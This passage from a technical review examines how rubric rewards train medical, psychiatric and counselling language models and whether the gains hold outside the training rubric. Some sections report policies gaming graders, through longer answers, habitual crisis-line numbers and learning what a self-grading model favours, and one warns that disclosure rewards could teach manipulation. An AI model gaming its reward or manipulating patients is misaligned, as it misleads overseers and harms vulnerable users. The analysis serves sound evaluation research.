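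Baichuan-M3 also divides the consultation into four stages, each with its own reward: asking questions, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making a final diagnosis. A case moves to the next stage only if its transcript scores above a threshold, which keeps early mistakes out of later training. The threshold probably also gives the policy less practice at recovering from a poorly taken history.

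Within a conversation, the team wanted to penalize a bad question without discouraging the good ones around it. It therefore gives the conversation an overall rubric reward, then reduces that reward for any turn with a fault:

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of turn $j$ and $R$ is the conversation's overall reward. $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards before any penalties. The factor $\gamma_j$ is 1 for a turn without faults, about 0.1 for a turn with a serious fault such as repeating a question, and about 0.9 for a turn with a minor fault such as stiff wording.

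Suppose four conversations with the same patient receive rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. In the highest-scoring one, an ordinary turn has an advantage of +1.41, a stiffly worded turn has +0.85, and a turn that repeats a question has −3.68. Training can therefore discourage the repetition while reinforcing the rest of the conversation.

But the formula only takes credit away, so asking the baby's age earns no more than any other faultless turn in the same conversation. If that conversation scores below average, training discourages the question about age too.

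The team compared this method with two simpler ones, using GPT-5 to judge repetition and coherence. With only an overall reward, the policy scored higher on the rubric but repeated more questions. Penalizing the whole conversation for repetition reduced the repetition but made the order of the questions much less logical. The team's method, which penalizes single turns, reduced repetition and kept the questions coherent.

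Baichuan-M3 pairs its rubric grader with the claim checker described earlier. The team describes using the checker's penalty in training for health advice, but not for consultations. It trained separate models for the two tasks, then combined their abilities in one model. In the combined model, the penalty cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The team measured these shares with a stricter version of the same checker. The checker compares claims with medical sources, so it is better suited to catching a wrong dose than a symptom the patient never reported.

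Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning on ScanBench, the team's own test of 303 simulated cases. This was 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 points above hospital physicians with at least five years' experience. GPT-4.1 checked how much of a list of about 29 items each conversation covered. A doctor who asks only what a case requires may score poorly on such a list, so the model's lead over the physicians doesn't show that it is a better clinician.

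Human experts checked the extra criteria for health advice, but the team doesn't say who wrote the consultation rubrics.

### One reward for the complete encounter

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole consultation after it ends. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to question a patient and then submit a diagnosis, an urgency level, a treatment plan, clinical notes and a summary for the patient. An encounter can contain up to 60 dialogue turns and eight further actions.

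Gemini 3.1 Pro invented more than 57,000 patient cases, drawing on US population statistics and a public dataset that links symptoms to diseases. A model checked the cases for consistency, and Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients. In one case, a woman has swollen lips and takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause such swelling. She says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks which one. In about 2% of the training mix, patients are deliberately difficult, for example by playing down an emergency or refusing to call an ambulance.

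The reward is a primary score minus penalties:

$$R = R_{\text{primary}} - R_{\text{penalty}}, \qquad R_{\text{primary}} = 3\sum_{d} w_d\,\bar{r}_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$ and $\bar{r}_d$ is its average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The primary score and the penalty each range from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from −3 to 3. The six dimensions contain 26 rated items, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 5.

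| Dimension | Weight | Items | What the grader rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | 6 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 1 | Accuracy and ranking of the possible diagnoses |
| Intake | 1/9 | 4 | Questions about symptoms, medication, lifestyle and exposures |
| Communication | 1/9 | 3 | Rapport, gathering information, responding to emotions |
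| Documentation | 1/9 | 9 | Qualities of the clinical notes, such as accuracy and brevity |
| Style | 1/9 | 3 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

Up to eight safety flags can add to the penalty. Four apply to every case, including inventing clinical information, which adds 2 points, and taking a contraindicated action, which adds 3. The other four apply only to the difficult patients, where missing a warning sign or underestimating the urgency adds 3. Three system penalties cover badly formatted actions, failing to end the encounter, and talking for too long. The length penalty starts at 0.1 after 30 turns and reaches 1 at 40. Without it, the policy went through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

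The 3-point flag for a missed warning sign prevents the trade described in the last section, because even a perfect primary score can't then produce a positive reward. Ordinary cases don't have that protection. In those, the worst possible urgency rating directly subtracts 0.20 points, and completely robotic questioning subtracts 0.17. The same urgency mistake should also lower the safety and overall quality ratings, and could trigger a 1-point flag for other safety violations, but good scores elsewhere could still make up for it.

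Clinicians' expertise shapes this reward mainly through existing tools. Liévin and colleagues adapted established scales for judging doctors' notes and communication, and based the management items on an earlier clinical evaluation. They developed the items for intake and style themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the correct diagnosis for each training case and later graded the encounter against it.

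### What improved, and who judged it

The researchers first tested the policy on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new difficult ones, using the training grader. The table shows the percentage of difficult encounters with each result.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good list of diagnoses, including the correct one | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
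| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The policy asked better questions but still missed a critical one in more than four out of ten encounters. Diagnosis improved less on ordinary cases, from 86.4% to 88.4%. These figures mainly show that the policy learned what the grader rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that their automated graders favour the trained model.

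Physicians provided stronger evidence by comparing 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced each one. Both models used a set of instructions and tools that experts had tuned for the original model. The physicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of pairs and for the completeness of its questions in 90.7%. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred it in 42.3%, preferred the original in 3.1% and saw no difference in the rest. They found no significant difference in invented information.

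Oncologists also compared the models on 100 cancer cases, although the training had not included oncology. They found that the trained model asked more targeted questions and identified warning signs earlier, but it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a frightened patient. The length penalty may encourage this, since combining questions reduces the number of turns.

Diagnostic accuracy also rose in outside simulations, from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of AgentClinic cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, but neither difference was statistically significant. All these tests, including those that physicians judged, used simulated patients.

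### Simulated conversations as prompts

Some developers use simulation only to produce the conversation, then train the policy on a single reply. A 31-billion-parameter medical model was trained this way in late 2026. The simulated users begin by revealing little, some or all of the relevant information. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the policy writes the next reply. The cases cover situations from the objectives of a national medical licensing exam, but a language model wrote the rubrics.

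This avoids running a simulated patient during reinforcement learning, and it can still teach a policy to notice missing information. The model's score on the context-seeking questions in HealthBench Hard rose from 22.9 to 47.3, although its communication score fell from 73.0 to 69.8. Other steps, including imitation of a stronger model's answers, contributed to both changes. The policy never receives a reply to its question, so it isn't trained to use one.

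The developers also found more evidence that adding up criteria encourages long answers. After 200 steps, a policy trained with explicit aggregation, which adds up the criteria, scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, and one trained with implicit aggregation scored 50.5. Deducting points for answers over 2,000 characters lowered the scores to 3.8 and 31.9. The developers chose implicit aggregation for the fixed-rubric stage. In a later stage, a model writes new criteria after comparing the policy's current answers with replies from four other models.

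### Fragments or whole encounters

Scoring fragments of a consultation gives much more frequent feedback than scoring the whole. A 20-turn consultation could provide about 20 fragments, each with its own rubric, whereas ResidencyRL's policy has to learn what to ask, how to diagnose and what to write in the notes from one score for the entire encounter.

A fragment reward can credit the question about the baby's age immediately, but only if the generated rubric includes a criterion for it. A whole-encounter reward doesn't need that criterion. If conversations that include the question end with the right advice more often, they will tend to score higher, and over many groups the policy will learn to ask it. As with single replies, though, training also reinforces whatever else those conversations contain, such as a needless question about rashes.

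Scoring fragments of a consultation can also reward a series of reasonable replies that never lead to a decision. The Baichuan-M2 team said it wanted to move to complete sessions so that the policy could learn to plan across turns. Baichuan-M3's stages partly achieve this, but of the three projects, only ResidencyRL scores the questions, diagnosis and treatment plan together. The projects used different starting models, patients and tests, so their results don't show which training approach works best.

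Whole encounters are more vulnerable to errors by the simulated patient. Suppose the parent reveals the baby's age unprompted in one of eight conversations. That conversation may earn the highest reward even though the policy never asked, and training would favour it over conversations in which the policy did ask. Baichuan-M2 can discard a faulty fragment and keep the rest of the consultation, but in ResidencyRL an early error can affect everything that follows.

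Liévin and colleagues' simulated patient checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of mistake, but some probably still get through. In their own example, the doctor asks a woman with swollen lips whether she smokes, drinks alcohol or uses recreational drugs. She replies, "No, nothing else", although her script says she has one or two drinks at weekends. The slip is harmless here, but if alcohol had been the hidden cause, the policy would have asked the right question and been misled by the answer.

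Using closely related models for every role adds another risk. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is wrong about a disease, it can write the error into a case and later reward the policy for making the same error. Baichuan-M2 reduces this risk somewhat by using real medical records, so the facts of the case don't come from the model that plays the patient.

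## Criteria for mental-health conversations

Tone matters more when someone hints at suicide than when a parent asks about a feverish six-week-old. Telling the parent that the baby must go to hospital is useful even if it sounds a little cold. But someone who hints at suicide may deny it if the model asks too bluntly, and a model that offers only sympathy may never find out whether they are suicidal. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension in psychiatric interviews, where a clinician who probes too hard can lose the patient's trust and one who concentrates on validation may never reach a diagnosis.

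General-purpose models are poor graders of psychiatric work. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) built a simulated psychiatric hospital from 1,193 de-identified patient records and compared different graders' ratings with specialists' on a scale from 1 to 5. A general-purpose model with an expert-approved rubric gave the specialists' exact rating only 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was better at ranking the work, with a weighted kappa of 0.677, but crowdworkers reached 0.904. The researchers also trained five small graders, partly on clinicians' choices between competing evaluations, and these reached a kappa of 0.944.

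A grader that agrees with specialists may still reward something other than good psychiatry. Human experts scored 1.22 out of 5 on the study's empathy scale, below every model in the main comparison, but they named the right disorder in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for the best model. Experts who ask short, businesslike questions probably seem cold compared with a chatbot, and a policy trained on this scale would learn to avoid that style.

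Many requirements concern what a model should not say. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but states clearly that no aircraft can do this. A reply about how frightening it must be to have one's thoughts stolen might sound just as kind, but it would support the delusion by assuming that the theft is real, so the grader has to notice such assumptions.

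The most dangerous conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 20,000 messages would include about ten of the first kind and two of the second, so developers have to deliberately collect or invent such cases.

Sometimes the risk is clear only when messages are read together. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is ordinary unless the same person wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. A grader that is given only the latest message would give full marks to an answer that just states the dose.

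### Simulated psychiatric interviews

In October 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues applied the ResidencyRL method, which rewards a complete consultation, to psychiatric intake. Intake is the first interview, in which a clinician takes the history, considers possible diagnoses and makes an initial plan. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

Clinicians designed the list of conditions and the format of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 48,243 cases, including the correct diagnosis and recommended treatment for each, and no clinician reviewed them individually. Psychiatric cases made up 48% of the training mix. Another 35% were general medical cases, so that the policy would still recognize physical illnesses that resemble psychiatric ones, such as an overactive thyroid, which can look like anxiety.

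Gemini 3 Flash plays the patient, who has a hidden mood, such as anxiety or frustration, and a hidden level of honesty. The patient may tell the truth, withhold facts or play them down. Before each of the patient's replies, one call to the model assesses how well the policy has just communicated and updates the mood and level of honesty. A second call writes the reply. The patient may therefore deny something early in the interview but admit it when asked the same question later.

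This gives the policy a reason to build rapport beyond the points it earns for communication, because patients who trust it reveal facts it needs for the diagnosis. In the paper's illustration, one policy asks about sensitive subjects too soon, gets a denial from the patient and misses a crisis. Another builds rapport first, learns of the danger and arranges emergency care.

Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the finished interview on 28 items, each rated from 1 to 5. The researchers adapted these items from their earlier medical rubric and from existing clinical scales. The table shows the weights in the automated tests, along with the grader's scores on 127 test cases that psychiatrists validated. Training uses finer checks within these categories.

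| Category | Items | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, including urgency and safety planning | 7 | 3/11 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Diagnosis and mental state | 2 | 3/11 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Alliance and communication | 5 | 2/11 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Psychiatric history and knowledge of medication | 5 | 2/11 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Clinical notes | 9 | 1/11 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

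Management and diagnosis carry about half the weight, so a policy can't earn a high score through empathy alone.

One of the two diagnosis items covers the mental state examination, in which a psychiatrist normally observes the patient as well as listening. The rubric limits this item to four things that text can show:

- whether the patient's thoughts follow one another coherently
- what the thoughts contain, such as paranoia or ideas of harm
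- orientation, memory and attention
- insight into the illness

The rubric leaves out eye contact, grooming, movement and tone of voice. The policy never sees or hears the patient, so giving points for describing these would reward it for making them up. Without these observations, the policy can't reliably detect intoxication or distinguish the slowness of severe depression from the withdrawal that schizophrenia can cause.

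### Penalties for dangerous mistakes

The training reward subtracts penalties from the clinical score:

$$R = 3C - F_{\text{critical}} - F_{\text{safety}} - E$$

$C$ is the clinical score, from 0 to 1. Each $F$ is the largest penalty in its group that the interview triggers, and $E$ covers technical errors and interviews that run past 30 turns. The software limits the total to between −6 and 3.

| Group | Fault | Penalty |
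|---|---|---|
| Critical | Recommending a contraindicated treatment | 3.0 |
| Critical | Inventing clinical information | 2.0 |
| Critical | Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 |
| Critical | Giving treatment instructions before finishing the assessment | 2.0 |
| Safety | Missing a warning sign | 2.0 |
| Safety | Agreeing to an inappropriate personal or out-of-scope request | 2.0 |
| Safety | Missing a critical question | 1.5 |
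| Safety | Underestimating the urgency | 1.5 |

Suppose a policy conducts an excellent interview, with a clinical score of 0.9, but misses a sign that the patient is planning suicide. It earns 2.7 points for the interview and loses 2 for the missed sign, for a reward of 0.7. A safe interview would earn less only if its clinical score were below about 0.23. The penalty therefore outweighs most differences in quality, though an excellent interview that misses the sign can still earn a positive reward.

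Taking only the largest penalty prevents one mistake from counting several times. It also means a policy that has missed a warning sign receives no further penalty for underestimating the urgency.

### What psychiatrists thought of the interviews

The researchers tested the policy with 32 psychiatrists who played patients by text. Each psychiatrist acted out the same case with the trained and untrained models, at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which was which. Both models had the same detailed clinical instructions. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists then rated the 120 transcripts.

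The panel gave the trained model the higher total score in 46 of 60 pairs, or 76.7%.

| Panel's rating | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Clinical details invented | 8.3% | 1.7% |

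The last two differences could be due to chance. A clinical skill rating of 3 means "satisfactory", so training brought a weak interviewer up to an acceptable standard. The study didn't compare either model with a psychiatrist.

The evidence on rapport is mixed. The psychiatrists who played the patients reported that the trained model followed 82% of the practices on a communication checklist, against 65% for the untrained model, and they rated it as more empathic. Their scores for the two models on a standard patient questionnaire did not differ significantly. Of the 18 clinical skills on the panel's list, only fostering a relationship did not improve significantly, although the automatic grader's scores had improved most for alliance and communication.

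Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training cases, graded them and supplied the main automatic evaluation, so the evaluation could favour a model that had only learned what Gemini scores highly. The gain in overall reward on the 127 test interviews was 0.270 with Gemini as the grader and 0.165 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. On the 60 pairs of interviews with psychiatrists, Gemini preferred the trained model in 55, including all 14 in which the panel had not preferred it. However, only one psychiatrist rated each transcript, so some of those 14 results may reflect a strict rater.

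The simulated patients also made interviewing look easier than it was. The trained model typically finished in 16 turns with them but took 60 with psychiatrists, who could talk for as long as they liked. The two settings used different interfaces, which may explain part of the gap.

For a harder test of safety, two panels of clinicians and other experts agreed on 21 clinical risks and 18 skills for handling difficult conversations. The researchers used these lists to create 256 simulated patients who hid a crisis, invented symptoms or put pressure on the model. Training cut the share of cases in which the model underestimated urgency from 30.5% to 12.9%, and the share in which it missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%. Most remaining failures involved patients who hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints.

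Schmidgall and colleagues recommend separate software that prevents an interview from ending until the model has covered the mandatory safety questions, because a filter that can block a dangerous prescription can't make the model ask a question it missed. They also say the system isn't ready to work without a clinician.

### Scoring psychiatric reasoning

In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small models with criteria written by five psychiatry experts. The models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning, so the study provides more evidence about psychiatric knowledge than about conversation.

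Five criteria cover clinical content: the cause of the illness, its symptoms, the examination findings, the competing diagnoses and the treatment. The other two cover clarity and organization. The reward is their sum:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j + s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{organization}}$$

Each clinical score $s_j$ is 0 or 2, and each style score is −1 or 1, so the total runs from −2 to 12. Lin and colleagues chose the lower range for style to give clinical accuracy more influence. It does have more influence overall, since the clinical criteria can change the reward by up to 10 points and the style criteria by only 4.

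Accuracy outweighs style because it has five criteria and style has two. The lower range for style, −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, doesn't contribute, because both ranges span 2 points and GRPO responds only to differences within a group. An answer with a wrong treatment plan in clear, orderly prose earns 10 points, the same as an orderly but unclear answer that gets all five clinical points right.

To apply the criteria, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 18,569 examples that GPT-5 had helped generate from psychiatry articles. Experts checked a tenth of the examples and found 83% of those acceptable.

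Three clinicians then rated 521 pairs of answers to test the reward model. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa or a similar statistic, ranged from 0.63 for identifying symptoms to 0.91 for organization. These ratings were not used to train the reward model.

The reward model agreed with the clinicians' majority much more often on style than on substance. Excluding cases where either rated the two answers equal, both gave the higher rating to the same answer every time for clarity and 97.2% of the time for organization, but only 71.7% of the time for clinical accuracy. Chance agreement would be 50%. Style therefore probably influenced training more than its share of the points suggests.

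The trained models' answers fit this explanation. Clinicians found the trained 8-billion-parameter model clearer than its untrained version on 64% of questions and less clear on about 2.5%. It made fewer clinical errors on 49% of questions but more on 22%. Even when training had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model's explanation became clearer on average.

Training with the psychiatrists' criteria raised the same model's accuracy on 1,737 difficult questions from 28.3% to 32.4%. Senior medical students scored 30.9%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only a correct final choice, reached 31.0%, or 23 fewer correct answers than training with the criteria. The researchers report a significance test only for the improvement over the untrained model.

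### Rewards for counselling and support

Counselling has no answer key, but it does have established scales for judging therapists. *TherapyGym* (2026) uses one of them, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, to reward complete ten-turn dialogues. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 6. The reward includes only the nine skills on which human raters had agreed at least moderately:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{c_i}{6} - 0.1 \sum_{j=1}^{4} u_j$$

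Here $c_i$ is the rating for skill $i$, and $u_j$ is 1 if the dialogue contains safety fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't.

The safety penalties are very small compared with the rewards for skill. One extra point on a single skill adds about 0.17 to the reward, while a safety fault subtracts 0.1. A dialogue with all four faults loses 0.4, which three extra points on one skill would more than offset. In the psychiatric intake study, missing a warning sign subtracts two thirds of the highest possible reward. *TherapyGym* reports tests of other settings, but with these numbers a policy could get a higher reward for a riskier style if the judge rated it more skilful.

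Leaving out skills that raters disagree on makes the reward more consistent. But those skills may still matter to clients, and the reward doesn't directly train the policy to preserve them.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains models to act as caregivers. One of its three rewards for a whole dialogue measures whether the conversation moved the patient towards a concrete step in their care without repeating itself or ending in escalation. This reward uses six weighted yes-or-no criteria, four for things to achieve and two for things to avoid, based on a clinical method for measuring progress towards goals. A Qwen model grades the training dialogues. Claude Opus 4.7 grades the final test with different rubrics, so a policy gains less on the test from having learned to satisfy the training grader.

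Other projects rely less on clinicians' standards. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model writes a new rubric at every turn, and the grader scores all the sampled replies against it. The method averages the scores within each broad quality before applying that quality's weight, so five criteria about warmth together count no more than one. A changing rubric suits a conversation in which someone first needs to be heard and later wants practical help. But if the rubric-writing model misses a sign of danger, the reward for that turn won't favour a reply that responds to it.

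*DeepSAGE* (2026) uses a policy to guide a course of cognitive behavioural therapy through 11 stages by choosing what the counsellor should try to do next. The reward, which uses no checklist, rises when the reply is relevant and the client discloses more, and falls with each turn spent in a stage. Clients may disclose more because they trust the counsellor or because they feel pressured. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that training a model to overcome a patient's guardedness could teach it manipulative shortcuts.

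### OpenAI's work with clinicians

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. They wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, analysed and rated different models' answers, and advised on the general approach.

OpenAI also develops detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired model behaviour in them. They cover severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the model. The guide on reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the model that displaces other relationships.

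OpenAI says the taxonomies help it teach the model and that it uses post-training to reduce unsafe answers. It does not say that it used the taxonomies, or any criteria from clinicians, as rewards. It could have trained the model to imitate the clinicians' ideal responses, or combined several methods. The results therefore show what OpenAI achieved with extensive clinical input, but they aren't evidence for rubric rewards in particular.

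| Area | Fall in non-compliant answers in real use | Compliance in automated tests, earlier and updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The first two columns of results measure compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomies, which also guided the training. The experts' judgments are more independent, and they show smaller improvements. However, the experts compared the updated model with GPT-4o, not the earlier GPT-5, so the columns don't measure the same change. The automated tests also use conversations chosen to provoke failures, so their failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

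### Danger that builds up over time

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret a request in light of earlier messages. If someone has shown signs of distress, a later question that would normally be harmless may call for a refusal, a calming reply or an offer of support.

The signs may also appear in separate conversations. A specially trained model therefore writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier exchanges that suggest a serious risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to such a risk. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a summary, how much of the past it should consider and for how long.

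In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These are internal results, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

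The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could make the model treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger. In everyday chats, though, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

OpenAI again mentions training without saying whether it used rubric rewards. A developer who used them would need to give the grader the earlier messages as well as the reply. The developer would also have to write the connection between messages into the criterion, for example "recognizes that the question about painkillers follows a statement about wanting to die".

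### When clinicians disagree

The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each approved 70% of responses at random would still agree 58% of the time.

Disagreement limits how good a reward can be. Suppose each response has one right verdict, and each clinician reaches it independently with probability $q$. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

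$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 71% to 77% implies that $q$ is between about 0.82 and 0.87. A perfect grader would then match any one clinician only 82% to 87% of the time. A reward built on a single clinician's verdicts would be wrong in 13% to 18% of cases, even if the grader copied those verdicts exactly. If $q$ is 0.85, taking the majority verdict of three clinicians cuts the error from 15% to about 6%, but requires three times as many verdicts.

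This calculation counts disagreement as error, but clinicians may also differ about what good care is. One clinician may ask about suicide at the first hint of risk, while another would wait until the person seems more at ease. A majority vote records the more common opinion, and training would then teach the policy to apply it to everyone.

Agreement was probably higher in Lin and colleagues' study because the clinicians could see the correct answer to each question. Experts may also agree more easily on which dangers matter than on whether a reply deals with them well. In the psychiatric intake study, at least 80% of the panel endorsed each of the 21 clinical risks. Clinicians can therefore help by writing criteria about specific actions, such as asking about a suicide plan, because these leave less to each rater's judgment than a criterion like "responds safely".

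### Rewording a crisis-line criterion

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis helplines when they may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. A rubric criterion for this behavior could go wrong.

Suppose someone writes that they haven't slept properly since their divorce and can't see the point of anything. The rubric gives 3 points for acknowledging their distress and 5 for mentioning a crisis line. Reply A contains only a sentence of sympathy and a crisis line number, and earns all 8 points. Reply B acknowledges the distress and asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, but it earns only 3 points because it doesn't mention a crisis line, so training favours reply A.

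The habit of giving a crisis-line number could then spread, as safety disclaimers did in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs. A rubric without the crisis-line criterion doesn't penalize mentioning the number, so the policy's best strategy is to give it in every reply that touches on emotion, even to a student nervous about an exam. A person who gets a number instead of a response may feel dismissed and stop talking.

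A clinician could reword the rubric for the message about the divorce:

- acknowledges the person's distress (+3)
- asks directly whether they are thinking about suicide (+8)
- offers a crisis line that serves their area while continuing the conversation (+2)

Reply A now earns 3 of 13 points, and reply B earns 11. If the grader wrongly credits reply A for the third criterion because the reply contains a number, reply A's total rises only to 5.

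Other conversations need different criteria. Where someone has described suicidal thoughts, giving a suitable crisis line could earn 8 points. Where nothing suggests danger, giving one could lose 2. The weights then determine how cautious the policy becomes. If a needed referral earns $w$ points and a needless one loses $c$, and the rubrics are otherwise on the same scale, mentioning the line pays when the probability of danger $p$ satisfies:

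$$p > \frac{c}{w + c}$$

Under the original rubric, the penalty $c$ for a needless referral was 0, so mentioning the crisis line raised the expected reward whenever there was any chance of danger. With a reward of 8 points for a needed referral and a penalty of 2 for a needless one, mentioning it raises the expected reward only when the chance of danger is above 20%. Clinicians may well consider that threshold too high, since a needless referral does far less harm than a missed one. To lower it to 5%, they would need to make the reward 19 times the penalty.

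## Whether gains hold outside the training rubric

HealthBench scores are the main evidence for most of the training methods described so far. A policy can raise its score by giving better advice, but also by learning what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward, such as a list of warning signs at the end of every answer. When the training criteria come from HealthBench or closely resemble its criteria, the score alone can't show how much of a gain comes from better advice.

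### How close the test is to the training

Testing a policy on the prompts it trained on gives the weakest evidence that its gains will hold elsewhere. In a pilot experiment, Lyu and colleagues split HealthBench into 3,000 conversations for training and 2,000 for testing. GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' rubric and a clinician's ideal answer for each training conversation and wrote three answers, which a small Qwen3 model learned to imitate. The Qwen3 model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training conversations, but fluctuated without lasting improvement on the test conversations. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows how reporting only the training score can suggest a gain that doesn't carry over to new conversations.

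Most studies avoid this by testing on different prompts from those used in training. The test criteria can still be related to the training criteria, though, and how closely they are related varies a good deal across the main training runs.

| Training run | Source of the training criteria | Relation to HealthBench's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GEAR | HealthBench's physicians | Same benchmark, other conversations |
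| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench runs | Physicians or models, for HealthBench conversations | Same benchmark, other conversations |
| *Health-SCORE* | 29 general criteria condensed from HealthBench | Derived from the benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues' ORBIT | A model that saw HealthBench rubrics as examples | Derived from the benchmark |
| *Baichuan-M2* | Models, following examples that clinicians chose | Separate, but the team tried out its length bonus on HealthBench |
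| Lyu and colleagues' ClinAlign | GPT-5.1's drafts, revised by physicians | Separate, with similar themes |
| Zhu and colleagues' ConRub-Med | Agreement among three models | Separate |
| Gunjal and colleagues, main medical run | GPT-4o, from reference answers | Separate |

ORBIT is the most disputed case. Wang and colleagues kept HealthBench Hard out of their seed rubrics and filtered the remaining ones for overlap in wording and meaning, so they did not train on the test. But they instructed the rubric-writing model to cover HealthBench's five axes (accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following) and to assign each criterion points on HealthBench's scale of −10 to 10. Lyu and colleagues object that rubrics seeded from a benchmark can make a policy overfit to it and generalise poorly to other clinical situations.

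They offer no test of ORBIT to support this, and ORBIT's own checks don't refute it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the training grader with one from another company, training raised the policy's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.2 to 17.2, compared with 17.9 under the original grader, so the gain probably doesn't come from a quirk of one grader. They also found few near-duplicates among the generated criteria, but criteria that differ from one another can still reward exactly what HealthBench rewards. Their main results all come from HealthBench Hard, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to a test by other authors.

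A milder version of the objection applies to ClinAlign. Its principles sort questions by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task, and the first three correspond to HealthBench themes. However, Lyu and colleagues did use tests from other authors. On LLMEval-Med, training with physician-revised rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score for understanding medical language from 49.8 to 55.9, alongside the reasoning and safety gains described earlier. This is evidence that the training carries over to someone else's checklist, but because LLMEval-Med also relies on expert checklists and a model grader, it doesn't show that the answers would look better without one.

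The same policy improved even more on Arena-Hard-v2, an automatically judged test of general prompts. Its score rose from 15.0 to 39.7 on difficult prompts and from 13.2 to 55.3 on creative writing. The answers probably became longer or better organised in ways that raise the automatic judge's scores. Lyu and colleagues take the gains as a sign of greater general usefulness, but their runs usually stopped within 20 steps, and so little medical training is very unlikely to have taught the model to write fiction.

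### Medical exams

A multiple-choice exam can be scored without a rubric or a model grader. It can show whether rubric training has damaged the model's medical knowledge or its ability to settle on one answer, though not whether a frightened parent would understand the model's advice.

Later work cites ConRub-Med as finding that rubric training raised HealthBench Hard scores and lowered multiple-choice accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' figures only partly support this. The table gives scores out of 100 for the two Qwen3 sizes they trained with the full method.

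| Test | 32B, before | 32B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 9.5 | 33.2 | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| MedXpertQA (difficult licensing and specialty questions) | 22.4 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| DiagnosisArena | 48.6 | 47.2 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| MedMCQA | 69.0 | 68.6 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| PubMedQA | 71.6 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
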